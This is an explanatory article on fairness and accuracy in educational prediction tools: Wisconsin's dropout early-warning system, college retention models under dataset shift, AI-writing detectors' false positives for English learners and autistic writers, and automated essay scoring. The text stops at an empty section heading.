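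False positive rates can differ widely between two groups even when flags are equally likely to be right in both. In 2019–20, about 94% of White students and 75% of Black students in Wisconsin graduated on time. Suppose that in each group DEWS flagged half of those who would not graduate, and that 30% of its flags were right. Among 1,000 White students, 60 would not graduate, and DEWS would flag 30 of them. Its 100 flags would also include 70 of the 940 graduates, a false positive rate of 7%. Among 1,000 Black students, 250 would not graduate, and DEWS would flag 125 of them. Its roughly 417 flags would also include 292 of the 750 graduates, a rate of 39%. The gap of more than 30 points comes entirely from the difference in graduation rates.

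Despite the arithmetic, the gap can still harm students. Among students on course to graduate, Black students were far more likely than White students to start high school with a dropout warning. The effect of a warning depends on how staff respond to it. Extra tutoring may help even a student who did not need it, but low expectations may do harm.

The calibration error ran in the opposite direction. Perdomo and colleagues found that, among students who in fact had an 80% chance of graduating, White students had scores of about 35 and the others had scores of about 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have reached White students before equally at-risk classmates. So DEWS could flag too many Black students who would graduate and still give Black students who needed help too low a priority for support.

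These problems arose without a new student population. The department built DEWS from Wisconsin's records for use with Wisconsin's students, and retrained it every year. A district that bought such a tool and asked only whether the training data came from similar students would have been reassured.

### Whether a flag changed anything

Perdomo and colleagues used the threshold as a natural experiment. A student who narrowly receives the high-risk label should be almost identical to one who narrowly avoids it, so they could attribute a jump in graduation at the cutoff to the label. They compared 1,888 students within one point of the cutoff, all in districts that used the system. Students labelled high risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate than those labelled moderate risk, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. For students labelled moderate rather than low risk,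 the difference was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

A gain of 5 points would be worth having, but the data is also consistent with no gain. When the researchers doubled the range of scores they included, the estimate for the high-risk label fell to 2.4 points. The method is also limited because staff could see the scores as well as the labels. If counsellors treated students scoring 75 and 76 alike, the method would detect no jump, even if the scores were helping both students.

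Other early warning systems have had mixed results. Perdomo and colleagues cite a randomised trial in 73 Midwestern schools, in which chronic absence fell slightly after a year but suspensions and low grades did not change. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) contrast Wisconsin with Georgia State University, where data-driven advising raised graduation by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. One likely reason for the difference is that the Georgia State programme included the advising. In Wisconsin, each school decided how to help the students who were flagged, and Perdomo and colleagues suspect that many schools lacked the guidance or money to provide much help.

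In an October 2023 letter, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told district administrators that it was pausing DEWS to explore tools that would "meet the current needs of school staff". The department did not mention accuracy or race in the letter, and it told districts to keep using local data.

### How much the school alone predicts

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the school and district, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 students set aside at random. Of the 11% of students the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those the school-level model rated most at risk.

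The researchers argue that this difference is irrelevant for deciding whom to help. An intervention that raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 points does so whether that chance started at 61% or 68%. This assumes that help works equally well for everyone who is not almost certain to graduate. If the students in most trouble gain more, individual scores are more useful than the researchers allow. The school-level model may even do better if borderline students gain more, which the researchers think is plausible, because the students it selects have higher attendance and test scores. However, it misses struggling students in successful schools. About 10% of the test students had a graduation chance below 90% according to the full model but were not in the school-level model's high-risk group.

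The comparison also affects how a teacher should read an AUC. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income and race that in most schools the full model gave nearly all students almost the same probability. Much of its statewide accuracy therefore came from distinguishing between schools. A ninth-grade team wants to know which of its own students need help, so the relevant AUC is the one within its school, which is probably lower than 0.80. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same pattern holds in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

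### Unequal errors in college predictions

Colleges use similar models to decide which students should see an adviser, and unequal errors occur outside Wisconsin too. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree, using data from a nationally representative study that had followed American tenth-graders since 2002. Among students who did earn one, the models wrongly predicted failure for 21% of Hispanic students, 19% of Black students, 12% of White students and 6% of Asian students. The opposite error also favoured Asian and White students. Among students who did not earn a degree, the models wrongly predicted success for 73% of Asian and 65% of White students, but only 33% of Black and 28% of Hispanic students.

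The training and test students came from the same national sample, so dataset shift did not cause these gaps either. As in Wisconsin, a single threshold applied to groups with different graduation rates will produce errors of this kind. The researchers also tried standard techniques for reducing bias, which generally failed to remove the disparities.

Inputs can also be more informative about some students than about others. Glandorf, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction*, studied 33,133 students at the University of California, Irvine. College grades predicted dropout better for students from traditionally disadvantaged backgrounds than for their peers. At enrolment the models depended on demographics and high-school results, but college grades soon mattered more, and later so did patterns of enrolment. The best model had an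 AUC of 0.83 after the first year and 0.91 after the second. A college that scores students on arrival therefore has weaker information about them than it will have later.

### Moving a model between universities

Josh Gardner, who also led the TableShift study, tested transfer directly with Renzhe Yu and others in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (2023). They used records from four US universities that together enrol more than 200,000 students a year. Each university trained a model to predict which students would drop out, and the researchers applied it unchanged at the other universities, without pooling any student data. The transferred models could perform about as well as local ones at all four universities and were no less fair. Combining models from several universities brought no further benefit.

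The four-university study is good evidence that a retention model can work on students who were not in its training data. It seems to conflict with the large losses of accuracy in TableShift. Part of the reason may be that the study evaluated models mainly by AUC, while TableShift measured accuracy, which can fall when only the base rate changes. The four universities had also agreed on common inputs and a common definition of the outcome, but a school that buys a finished product cannot assume such agreement.

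Four universities are too few to show when transfer will fail. Yao, Cortez and Yu (2025) later examined whether information about institutions could help in choosing a model to borrow. *When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) summarises their result: transfer tended to work better when the source and target institutions were more alike. A college could use that finding to choose among several models, but it would still need its own students' outcomes to know whether the chosen one was good enough.

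### When older records make a model worse

A college that trains its own model must decide how many past years of data to include. More years provide more examples, but the oldest records describe students and courses that may have little in common with today's. Yao and colleagues studied this trade-off first in a simulation and then in 12 years of records from 23 minority-serving community colleges in one southern state.

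To do so they had to measure each kind of shift separately. For covariate shift in numerical inputs, they first condensed the inputs into a smaller set of combined variables. For each of these, they compared the cumulative distributions F in the training and test data and took the largest vertical distance between them:

D = max over z of |F_train(z) − F_test(z)|

D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For yes-or-no inputs, the measure combines the difference in the share of students who have the characteristic with a standard measure of association. The covariate-shift score is the average of the numerical and yes-or-no results.

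Concept shift is harder to measure because nobody observes P(Y|X) directly. In the simulation, the researchers had written the rule that produced the outcomes, so they could compare the old and new rules for each simulated student. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. For the real colleges, they used the outcomes of the students with the most similar records to estimate each student's chance of returning. They did this for the training years and again for the test year, then measured the divergence between the estimates.

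Such an estimate also picks up covariate shift, because a student's nearest neighbours change when the mix of students does. The researchers therefore removed whatever part of the concept-shift score the covariate-shift score could predict. This correction probably removes some real concept shift too, because both kinds of shift tend to grow as the records get older.

The simulation covered 50 periods with 5,000 students each. The researchers trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, on a window of past periods and always tested it on the latest period. They gradually extended the window further back in time.

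| Simulated change over time | Effect of adding older data on AUC |
|---|---|
| None | Small early gain, then flat |
| Covariate shift only | Flat |
| Concept shift only | Stable at first, then a steady decline |
| Both | A decline, but a milder one |

With concept shift alone, a rise of 0.1 in the concept-shift score was associated with a fall of about 0.04 in AUC. With both kinds of shift, the fall was about 0.07. Covariate shift had no significant effect in either case.

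Covariate shift was harmless here partly because of the simulation's design. The simulated outcomes followed a logistic formula and the model was a logistic regression, so with the right weights it would be correct for every mix of students. Real outcomes do not follow such a simple formula, so a simple model fitted to one mix of students can be wrong about another, as in the earlier British smoking example.

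The real data covered 1,307,789 first-time students who entered the colleges between 2010 and 2021. The models predicted whether a student would return the following autumn, and the researchers tested them on the students who entered in 2021. As older years were added to the training data, the AUC changed little at some colleges, rose slowly at others, and rose and then fell at a third group. Across all the colleges, neither kind of shift had a significant effect. The researchers then divided the models into three groups by training set size. In the group with the most data, a rise of 0.1 in the concept-shift score went with a fall of about 0.05 in AUC (p = 0.003). The effects of covariate shift were small and inconsistent.

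That result deserves some caution, because the researchers looked for it after the main analysis had found nothing. The single test year also fell during the pandemic, when older records may have been an unusually poor guide. Their conclusion that the two kinds of shift together can compound the damage is also doubtful. They based it on a positive interaction between the two in the larger training sets. But they were predicting AUC, for which higher is better, so a positive interaction would normally mean that each shift does less harm when the other is present. The milder decline in the simulation is also consistent with that reading.

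The findings on fairness are clearer. In the simulation, when the rule changed for only one group, the model became less accurate for that group as older data accumulated. It became slightly more accurate for the other group, whose stable pattern increasingly shaped the model. At the real colleges, the researchers compared four groups defined by gender and underrepresented-minority status. Each additional 0.1 difference between the groups' concept-shift scores was associated with a gap between the highest and lowest AUC that was about 0.06 wider (p = 0.002). Differences in covariate shift had no detectable effect. No group did worst at every college, so a college cannot assume that the group harmed elsewhere will also be the one harmed on its campus.

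A community college learns within a year whether a student has returned, so it can discard old records, but Wisconsin had to wait at least four years to learn whether an eighth-grader had graduated. Long-range predictions like Wisconsin's have to use older data, even if that makes them less accurate.

### Good rankings, wrong risk levels

Most of the studies above judge models by AUC, which measures only how well they rank students by risk. Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces*, also examined the predicted probabilities. They followed 389 computer science students in three courses at two German universities: theoretical computer science and logic at University A, and logic at University B. The models used weekly records of submissions, study sessions and exercise marks to predict who would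 fail or barely pass the final exam. The share of students at risk was 62% and 56% in the two courses at University A but only 14% at University B.

Models trained on University A's logic course worked moderately well in the university's other course early and late in the term, but were near chance in the middle. At University B, their classifications were close to random. Random forest and XGBoost, which had looked almost perfect on the course they were trained on, transferred no better than a simpler regression. When the researchers adjusted the threshold to suit the share of at-risk students in the new course, the classifications improved substantially. The AUC stayed the same because moving a threshold does not change how students are ranked.

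Suppose a model trained on the logic course at University A gives three students at University B risks of failing of 70%, 50% and 30%. If the two universities differ only in the base rate, the students' true risks are about 23%, 11% and 5%. The order is still right, so an adviser who starts with the highest-risk student and works down the list until time runs out would still contact the right students. But a lecturer who contacts everyone with a predicted risk of 50% or more would contact two of the three, though neither is likely to fail.

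Schwerter and colleagues tried to correct the probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to cases with known outcomes to convert a model's scores into better-calibrated probabilities. The correction worked well within University A, even when they moved the model to the other course. At University B, the models still overestimated the risk. A curve fitted at one university reflects that university's base rate, so it cannot correct for a much lower rate elsewhere.

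The universities also used exercises differently. At University A, exercises earned bonus points towards the exam grade. At University B, students needed a minimum number of points to sit the exam, and the instructor reported that many stopped submitting work once they had enough. A drop in submissions late in the term could therefore mean trouble at University A but a requirement already met at University B, which would be concept shift. University B's entry rule may also have kept the weakest students out of the exam and so contributed to the low rate of 14%.

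If only the base rate differs, a college can correct the probabilities using just last year's failure rate, though the study's threshold adjustment gave optimistic results because it used the true rate for the current term. If the meaning of the inputs has changed, the college needs outcomes for individual students, and a single course may not provide enough of them. At University B, for example, 14% of 148 students is about 21 people.

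## AI-writing detectors and students who write differently

A college can eventually check its dropout predictions against who left, but a teacher who runs an essay through an AI-writing detector may never learn who wrote it. The detector is a classifier that scores a text and labels it as AI-written if the score passes a threshold. Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that a plagiarism checker can show the passage a student copied, but a detector has no such evidence. The teacher therefore cannot check the label against anything.

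Chambers and Kelley cite a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers said they used AI-writing detectors regularly. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as White and Latino teenagers. Some of those accusations may have come from a teacher's suspicion, without any detector.

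### Perplexity and trained classifiers

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, based on the words before it. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, define the related quantity of entropy for a text of N words d₁ to d_N (strictly tokens, which can be parts of words):

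entropy = −(1/N) · Σ log P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = exp(entropy)

After "I look forward to hearing from", a model gives "you" a probability close to 1, so that word adds almost nothing to the sum. A word with a probability of one in a thousand adds about 6.9. If every word in a text had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20.

Chatbots build sentences from words that a language model rates as likely, so their text tends to have low perplexity. Al Ali and colleagues measured an average entropy of 3.30 (a perplexity of about 27) for human text from a large collection of Czech books, newspapers and magazines, and 2.14 (a perplexity of about 8.5) for imitations by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

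A threshold halfway between the two averages would work well for that collection but badly for other kinds of writing. Thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, had an average entropy of only 2.34. Given how widely the abstracts varied, the same threshold would label roughly 85% of them as machine-written. Formal, conventional prose is predictable even when a person writes it, so low perplexity is weaker evidence of AI in an abstract than in a novel.

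Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, divide detectors into three families. The simplest use statistics such as perplexity directly. "Zero-shot" detectors also use a language model's probabilities, but in more elaborate ways. Binoculars, for example, compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same text. The third family consists of classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing.

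A trained classifier can use any pattern that separates its examples, including patterns that have nothing to do with authorship. Al Ali and colleagues trained one on Czech text and tested it on essays by native-speaking schoolchildren, and it wrongly flagged 28% of them as AI-written. The essay files contained non-breaking spaces, a special character that looks like an ordinary space. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the classifier wrongly flagged 58% of the essays. The training data contained no non-breaking spaces, and the researchers suspect that the classifier had learned to treat any rare symbol as a sign of a human writer.

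Students who are still learning English could therefore be falsely flagged for two separate reasons. A small vocabulary can make their writing more predictable, which can lead detectors based on perplexity to flag it. And if the training data contains little writing like theirs, a trained classifier may misclassify it whatever its perplexity.

### The 2023 test with TOEFL essays

The best-known evidence comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven widely used detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, from a Chinese educational forum, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at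 least one. Those 18 essays had lower perplexity than the rest, meaning their wording was easier for a language model to predict.

Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the word choices in the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. Perplexity rose in the first case and fell in the second.

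In *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, a post for the detector company Pangram, Emi (2025) objects that the researchers counted text modified by a GPT model as human. This is a fair criticism of the second result, because a detector that flagged an American essay after ChatGPT had simplified it may have been right. But it does little to weaken the first result, in which the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays far less often after ChatGPT had edited them. Vocabulary clearly had a strong effect on these seven detectors.

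It is less clear how much of the original gap was due to native language. With 91 essays, the margin of error for a single detector is about 10 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a gap of 56 points. But the two sets of essays also differed in other ways. The TOEFL writers were preparing for a university entrance test, while the American writers were about 13 or 14 years old. The TOEFL essays came from one country's test-takers and, according to the detector company Turnitin, were all shorter than 150 words. Young writers also make spelling mistakes, which raise perplexity and so would have made the American essays less likely to be flagged.

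Liang and colleagues made a closer comparison using the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035), even after the researchers adjusted for review scores. This supports their explanation, though an author's country is only a rough guide to their first language, and the comparison measured perplexity, not false flags. They called their work a pilot study and warned that most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

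### Newer detectors on the same essays

Since then, other people have run newer detectors on the same 91 TOEFL essays.

| Detector | Tested by | TOEFL essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors in 2023, average | Independent researchers | 61% |
| Best of those seven | Independent researchers | 48% |
| Plagramme | Independent researchers | 23% |
| GPTZero | Its vendor | 1.1% |
| Pangram | Its vendor | 0% |

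The vendors' results are hard to interpret because the essays have been public since 2023, and any company could have adjusted its detector to them. Emi writes that Pangram keeps the essays out of its training data, but a result of 0 out of 91 is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Emi also notes that GPTZero labelled another 6.6% of the essays as possibly containing AI text, which a suspicious teacher might treat as a flag.

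The Plagramme result comes from Al Ali and colleagues, who chose this commercial detector because it did well on their Czech documents. It flagged none of the American essays, so a gap of 23 points remained. Its scores on the English essays barely correlated with entropy, so something other than predictability caused the false flags. Even if a vendor stops relying on perplexity, its detector can still do worse for English learners.

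### Learners of Czech

The main part of the Czech study compared 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 essays of similar length by native-speaking schoolchildren. The learners' essays had higher entropy, 3.48 against 3.19, the opposite of the pattern in English. Al Ali and colleagues explain that learners' limited vocabulary makes their writing more predictable, while their mistakes make it less so. The mistakes had the larger effect because Czech words have many endings to get wrong. Among advanced writers, with only 29 essays in each group, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

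The researchers tested Plagramme and two classifiers of their own. The table shows false positive rates, with the thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021 in the last column.

| Detector | Learners' essays | Native schoolchildren's essays | Thesis abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 8.7% | 6.2% | 80.2% |
| Neural classifier, trained with random noise | 32.6% | 37.7% | 35.0% |
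| Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

None of the detectors was consistently worse for learners. Plagramme's figures come from samples of 100 documents, which are too small to detect a difference of one or two percentage points. The type of writing affected the word-frequency classifier's results far more than the writer's first language did. Its false positive rate was only 1% on new texts from the collection it was trained on.

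Other studies still find differences in English. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites work by Stowe and colleagues in which learners' essays were labelled machine-written more often across sixteen systems. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four open-source detectors on more than 200,000 samples grouped by features such as dialect, age and school grade. All three work for Superhuman, which makes the writing assistant Grammarly. They found consistent disparities and emphasised low recall for underrepresented groups, meaning that the detectors missed more of the AI text written in those groups' styles. That error lets AI text through rather than falsely accusing anyone, so unequal treatment by a detector does not necessarily mean more false accusations against the disadvantaged group.

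### Manuscripts before and after editing

Park and colleagues compared two versions of the same document, because two groups of writers always differ in ways other than the one being studied. They obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers of English from Wordvice, a professional editing company in South Korea, along with the versions its editors had corrected. Most were academic papers or application documents. They ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions. The table shows some of the results for documents from 2018 to 2022, when the writers are unlikely to have used AI.

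| Detector | Type | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Word statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Editing made MAGE less likely to flag a document and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to, and heavier editing tended to produce larger average changes in score. The effect of polishing a learner's English therefore depends on the detector, although the 2023 study might suggest one predictable effect.

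The false positive rates alone are weak evidence of bias against non-native writers. The study had no native writers for comparison, so Fast-DetectGPT might have flagged a quarter of their manuscripts too. The rates near 100% may also result from badly set thresholds. The researchers converted the 13 detectors' different kinds of scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold for all of them. A detector that flags every human document at 0.5 is useless at that threshold, but it might separate human from AI text at a higher one. The study could not test this because it included no AI text.

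Park and colleagues acknowledge that the rates depend on the threshold but argue that the before-and-after comparisons do not. This is true for the change in average score, but the change in the share flagged does depend on the threshold, because editing cannot raise a rate that is already 100%.

One of the three authors works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited English, though the mixed results don't obviously favour the company. A bigger limitation for schools is that the study covers no proprietary commercial detectors, which are what institutions usually buy.

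### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics have said that readers or detectors mistake their writing for AI. Chambers and Kelley looked for evidence in about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums with a similar style of personal story. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 1.9% of the posts by likely-autistic writers and 1.5% of the others. Posts from the autism forums were shorter, and the detector flagged short texts more often, so the researchers repeated the test with every post cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%.

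The difference is statistically significant but amounts to four or five extra flags per thousand posts. The likely-autistic posts were, if anything, slightly less predictable, so low perplexity does not explain the difference. The forums' topics differed, and the researchers could not confirm who was autistic. They argue that the true gap may be larger, because some people in the general forums are autistic too, which would make the two groups look more alike. The study covers only one detector, designed to recognise GPT-2 text. It is a good reason to test current products on autistic students' essays, but the results of those tests cannot be predicted from it.

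Park and colleagues also used a version of this 2019 detector, listed as RoBERTa in the table above. It flagged under 2% of Reddit posts and 93% of academic manuscripts at the same threshold. The kind of writing may account for much of that difference, but one this large could also come from how the two teams ran the program.

### Independent tests of commercial detectors

Commercial detectors have done much better in recent tests. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of them (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open-source RoBERTa detector on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020. The passages came from news, blogs, novels, résumés, product reviews and restaurant reviews. The open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of passages, depending on the genre, while none of the commercial detectors flagged more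 than 2.4% in any genre.

In 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested the same three commercial products at their default settings. According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, the human-written part of the test was 495 passages by 99 authors, all from before ChatGPT.

Neither test included student essays. The closest evidence comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), a study of applications to an American master's programme in public policy that required five essays of 250 to 500 words. The researchers measured how many applicants had at least one essay wrongly flagged, using applications from the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT.

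| Detector | Six everyday genres | Blogs, fiction and science | Applicants with any essay flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0% | 0.3% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 3.8% | Not tested |

Isley and colleagues also found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test such as TOEFL. This is the strongest evidence against the 2023 finding, because the essays were real and written for the same purpose. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, but they got similar results with Pangram.

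A school might still see more errors. People who apply to a competitive master's programme write English well and have time to revise, unlike a fourteen-year-old who arrived in the country last year. The researchers also counted only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI written" verdicts. When they included less confident verdicts and texts that GPTZero called "mixed", the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. A teacher who treats a "mixed" verdict as grounds for an accusation is using the detector in this less reliable way.

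The thresholds in the first column of results are even more favourable to the detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best one for each detector in each genre using the same passages on which they then measured the errors. For Pangram, they chose 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, an adjustment no teacher could make. But Pangram also did well when they fixed the threshold in advance, and it was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much more AI text. All three commercial detectors generally erred most often on short reviews, which matters for schools because many homework answers are short.

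None of these tests included Turnitin, which many universities use to check for plagiarism. Bloomberg's 2024 investigation *Do AI Detectors Work?* reported that Turnitin had declined to make its detector available for testing.

### Vendors' figures for English learners

Vendors responded to the 2023 study by publishing their own tests. In The Markup's *AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating* (2023), Turnitin's chief product officer said the company had trained its detector on writing by multilingual students and by English speakers in several countries. If the training data lacked writing by English learners, as dataset shift would suggest, this addresses the cause.

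In an October 2023 blog post, Turnitin described a test on up to 2,000 texts in each of four groups, which separated native writers from English learners and texts above 300 words from those below. For the longer texts, it found no statistically significant difference between learners and native writers. The post's text does not state the two rates, but Emi gives them as 1.4% for learners and 1.3% for native writers. With 2,000 texts in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.7 points, so the true rate for learners could be noticeably higher than for native writers, or slightly lower.

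For texts between 150 and 300 words, Turnitin found a larger gap and a false positive rate significantly above its target of 1%. The company had already stopped its detector from scoring anything under 300 words. This minimum length protects students from the least reliable results, but it also leaves much of what beginners in English write unscored.

Pangram reports much lower rates. Emi tested it on 25,021 texts by English learners, and it wrongly flagged eight, a false positive rate of 0.032%. At Pangram's general rate of 0.01%, it would be expected to flag only two or three of these texts. Emi describes the rate for learners as not significantly higher, but chance alone would rarely produce eight false positives. Learners may therefore face a higher risk from Pangram too, although a rate of three in ten thousand would matter little in a single school.

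Emi attributes the low rate to training data that includes learners' writing, other languages and informal text from the internet. Pangram's developers also search for human texts that the detector mistakes for AI and add similar ones to the training data. As support, the post cites a 2024 study in which researchers at the testing organisation ETS trained simple detectors on essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and found no bias against non-native writers. They did not test commercial products, so their result shows that representative training data can prevent this bias, but not that any vendor has prevented it.

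Published false-positive rates for AI detectors are not all comparable. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives rates for academic writing of 0.51% for Turnitin, taken from one of Turnitin's own reports, and 0.004% for Pangram. Bloomberg's figure of 4% for Turnitin is the rate for single sentences. Turnitin claims a rate of less than 1% only for documents in which its detector finds at least 20% AI writing, because lower scores are more often wrong.

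Even a low false-positive rate adds up over a school career. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays, independently each time, a student who hands in eight essays a year has about an 8% chance of at least one false flag that year, and about a 33% chance over 40 essays. But the errors are probably not independent. If a student's usual style resembles the writing that the detector classifies as AI, it may flag that student repeatedly and almost never flag a classmate. An average of 1% across all students can hide this difference. A second flag on the same student is then weaker evidence than it seems, because the student's style may have caused both.

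Teachers can also introduce bias by choosing whose work to check. Emi warns that a teacher who suspects English learners of dishonesty may run their essays through a detector more often. Those students would then receive more false flags than their classmates, even if the detector were equally accurate for everyone.

### Students who use AI to correct their English

A false positive rate measures how often a detector flags text written without AI. It doesn't cover essays that students write themselves and then ask a chatbot to polish, as many English learners do and some teachers allow. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, simulated this by having an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, improve the prose of 642 abstracts from published papers. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram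 flagged 64% of the rewritten versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. For rewritten abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

In one sense these flags are correct, because an AI did change the wording. But a teacher cannot tell from them whether the student or the chatbot supplied the ideas. The instructions allowed the model to rewrite sentences, so a student who asks only for grammar corrections may be flagged less often. The researchers did not test that, and they did not use student essays.

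The detectors also flagged some of the more recent abstracts before any rewriting, at rates that varied by subject. Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. These are not necessarily false positives, because the authors may have used AI. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher. But their analysis mixed original and rewritten abstracts, so it can't show whether a student who writes formally without help is more likely to be flagged.

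A detector with equal false positive rates across groups can therefore still flag one group more often. In the last year that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. The programme had forbidden AI, so a flag suggested that an applicant had broken the rules. If a teacher allows AI help with language, the same pattern would put far more English learners under suspicion for something they were allowed to do.

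### Universities that stopped using detectors

The Markup reported that OpenAI withdrew its AI-writing detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy, and that the education non-profits Quill.org and CommonLit withdrew theirs. Universities followed, and by October 2026 Chopra (2026) was describing a broader move away from detectors in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes several universities' policies. Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023, Yale has switched it off, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to provide a detector for the whole university.

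Vanderbilt based its decision partly on an estimate of how many papers would be wrongly flagged. Its students had submitted 75,000 papers in 2022, so a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 false flags. Washington State University cancelled its contract in February 2026 after a similar calculation. Its detector had checked almost 150,000 assignments in one term, and the university estimated that nearly 1,500 flags were false. Both estimates assume a 1% false positive rate, which neither university had measured on its own students. The Washington State estimate also treats every assignment as human-written, so it is probably somewhat too high.

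Washington State's disciplinary boards found the student not responsible in one out of three AI cases they heard from 2023 to 2025, because the detector's result was the only evidence and the boards did not consider it sufficient proof. Some of those students may have used AI, so these cases don't show that a third of the flags were wrong. Turnitin itself advises teachers to use its score to start a conversation with the student, and Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories before any penalty.

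A teacher without a detector still has to decide which essays to suspect. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each for signs of AI. Their ratings had an AUC of 0.70, with GPTZero's verdicts treated as correct, and one officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. Practice may help a great deal. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a study in which five people who used language models daily made only one mistake on 300 articles. But readers can be biased too. Chambers and Kelley describe an admissions officer whose criteria for spotting AI-written essays closely resembled published descriptions of how autistic people tell stories.

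## Automated essay scoring, from trained scorers to large language models

An essay scorer is a program that marks a piece of writing, often on a scale from 1 to 6, so it is a classifier whose categories have an order. A teacher can check its result by marking the essay and comparing, but has no similar way to check the verdict of an AI-writing detector. Older scorers learned from essays that people had already marked. Many teachers now paste an essay into a general chatbot instead, which needs no training on marked essays from their school.

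### How a trained scorer learns to mark

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs TOEFL and the GRE, built a well-known scorer called e-rater. To train it, ETS collects thousands of essays that human raters have marked. A program converts each essay into a short list of numbers, called features. They include errors in grammar and usage, the sophistication of the vocabulary, the number of discourse elements (such as a main claim or a supporting point) and the average length of those elements. A regression then finds the weights w that bring a simple sum as close as possible to the human marks:

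predicted mark = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

ETS rescales e-rater's scores to have the same average and spread as the human marks. The average difference between the two is therefore zero across all the training essays, but e-rater can still mark one group too high and another too low.

This can happen because the features only stand in for quality. The number of discourse elements times their average length is roughly the essay's length, so longer essays tend to get higher marks. Length is a useful signal when students who have more to say write more. Suppose each extra 100 words in the training essays goes with an extra half mark. If students at one school have learned to add 150 words of stock phrases, the scorer will give them an extra 0.75 of a mark that a human rater would not. This is concept shift, because the relationship between length and quality has changed.

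An automated scorer also needs enough training examples from each group of students. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of English learners in the training data for scorers of middle-school science answers. They found no bias and no distortion of the score gap between English learners and other students when the data included about 1,000 or 30,000 English learners, but they saw possible problems with about 200.

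### e-rater and human raters on the GRE

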